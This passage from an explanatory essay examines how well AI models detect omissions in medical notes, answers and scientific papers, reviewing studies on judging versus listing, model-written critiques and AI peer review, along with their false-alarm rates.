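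False alarms rose about eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the single prompt. The single prompt's sensitivity hardly changed, so its main problem was the cut-off, which flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. More than 90% of the benchmark's complete notes scored 10, but only 56% of the real notes that had passed the audit did. A hospital would have to set the cut-off using its own notes, including a set it knew to be complete.

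The pipeline's sensitivity fell, and on real notes it was no better than the ordinary judge by this measure. Some of its false alarms may have been omissions the audit missed, so its true sensitivity could be higher. The ordinary judge's improvement may also be misleading, because real notes often contain several errors and the judge could have flagged an incomplete note for a false statement in it.

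The pipeline's flags are easier to assess because they name the missing fact. It flagged 45 of the 87 incomplete notes, and in 34 of them (39% of the 87) it named the omission that the audit had confirmed. However, software matched the wording, and nobody checked each match by hand.

If one note in ten had an omission, about half of the pipeline's flags would be right at the benchmark rates, but only a fifth at the rates for real notes.

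The advantage of listing facts may also shrink as ordinary judges improve. With a Gemini model as the judge and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline's method caught 22.1% of incomplete benchmark notes, while an ordinary judge caught 16.5%.

### When there is no source to list from

The pipeline gets its facts from a transcript, but a checker reading the ibuprofen reply has only the question and the answer, and neither mentions kidneys. The checker has to identify kidneys as relevant on its own before it can check whether the reply covers them.

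Models are worse at listing everything that belongs in a set than at judging whether a given item belongs. In one of several tests in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models saw a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted the rule. F1 scores rose with model size, from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so even the largest model listed the words poorly when it could see them all.

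Other evaluations gave the models no candidates. In one, models had to list words with a given meaning, and the researchers compared the lists with a dictionary database. In another, models had to write automatic tests that would accept every correct version of a computer program. Models that were good at judging whether a program was correct (F1 of 0.74 to 0.90) wrote tests that accepted only 19 to 42% of correct programs, because the tests included requirements that the task didn't mention.

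Most of these models answered without reasoning first. When the researchers let GPT-5.1 reason, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01 in a test with a simple rule. But reasoning didn't improve the program tests that GPT-5.1 wrote, and it only narrowed the gap for Claude Opus, from 0.27 to 0.10. Answering a medical question is more like writing program tests, since no simple rule generates every risk that a reader should know about.

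Gaps in a model's list are also hard for another model to find. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, models detected extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Some detections were luck, because the models also reported errors in correct keys. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for extra items and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

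A model checking the ibuprofen reply would do better with a source, such as the drug's label. It could list the label's warnings, including the one about kidneys, and check whether the reply covers each one, much as it would check a summary against the original text. But the label is long, and the model would have to pick out what matters to this reader, possibly without knowing which tablets they take.

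If the second model picked too many items to check for, it would flag almost every answer. When Fox and colleagues set their pipeline to flag notes missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of incomplete notes but also flagged 35.7% of complete ones. A short list written by a pharmacist would avoid some of these false alarms, but each kind of question would need its own list.

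### Do machine critiques help people?

A model that checks answers protects readers only if they act on its correct warnings and dismiss the wrong ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write criticisms of summaries and found that the criticisms helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. A flaw in a summary can be a missing point or a false one, so the overall result doesn't show how much the criticisms helped with omissions.

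Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did similar work on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which suggests that people can filter out some false alarms. False alarms about omissions may be harder to filter out, because a critic can usually point to a faulty line of code but can't point to something that is missing.

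A study of AI peer review shows what these false alarms can look like in newer models. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the papers' human reviewers, and the others came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read each paper's supplementary files and code.

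The scientists judged between 82% and 86% of each model's criticisms to be correct. They judged 92% correct for the human reviewer they considered best on each paper and 79% for the one they considered worst. The models also found problems that the human reviewers had missed. About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct.

But the models sometimes reported that something was missing from a paper when it was there. Of the 260 comments in which scientists described a weakness of the AI reviews, 37 were about this mistake. The scientists chose when to comment, so these figures don't give an error rate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied that the paper described the correction in lines 489 to 496. Kim and colleagues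 think such mistakes happen when a model has too much material to hold at once, summarises it and loses details.

Other criticisms were accurate but applied the wrong standard of completeness. This was the most common type of weakness, with 54 comments. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but the scientist explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such material internally and that nobody expects authors to publish it.

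Using several models may not fill the gaps that one leaves. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different models, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. The study's three models together raised only 46% of the points that the human reviewers made, though each model could make at most five criticisms and the reviewers had no limit.

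This study measured the quality of the criticisms, so it doesn't show whether reading them helps anyone notice more. Readers can at least quickly check a warning that names the missing item, as the scientist did by citing line numbers. Someone who reads "This answer does not mention your kidneys" can look through the answer and then ask a pharmacist.

The absence of a warning is much less informative. If one note in ten had an omission and the pipeline performed as it did on the benchmark, an unflagged note would still have about an 8% chance of an omission. But readers may treat a second model's approval as a reason to stop checking, much as people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues accepted more wrong answers when they saw an AI explanation.
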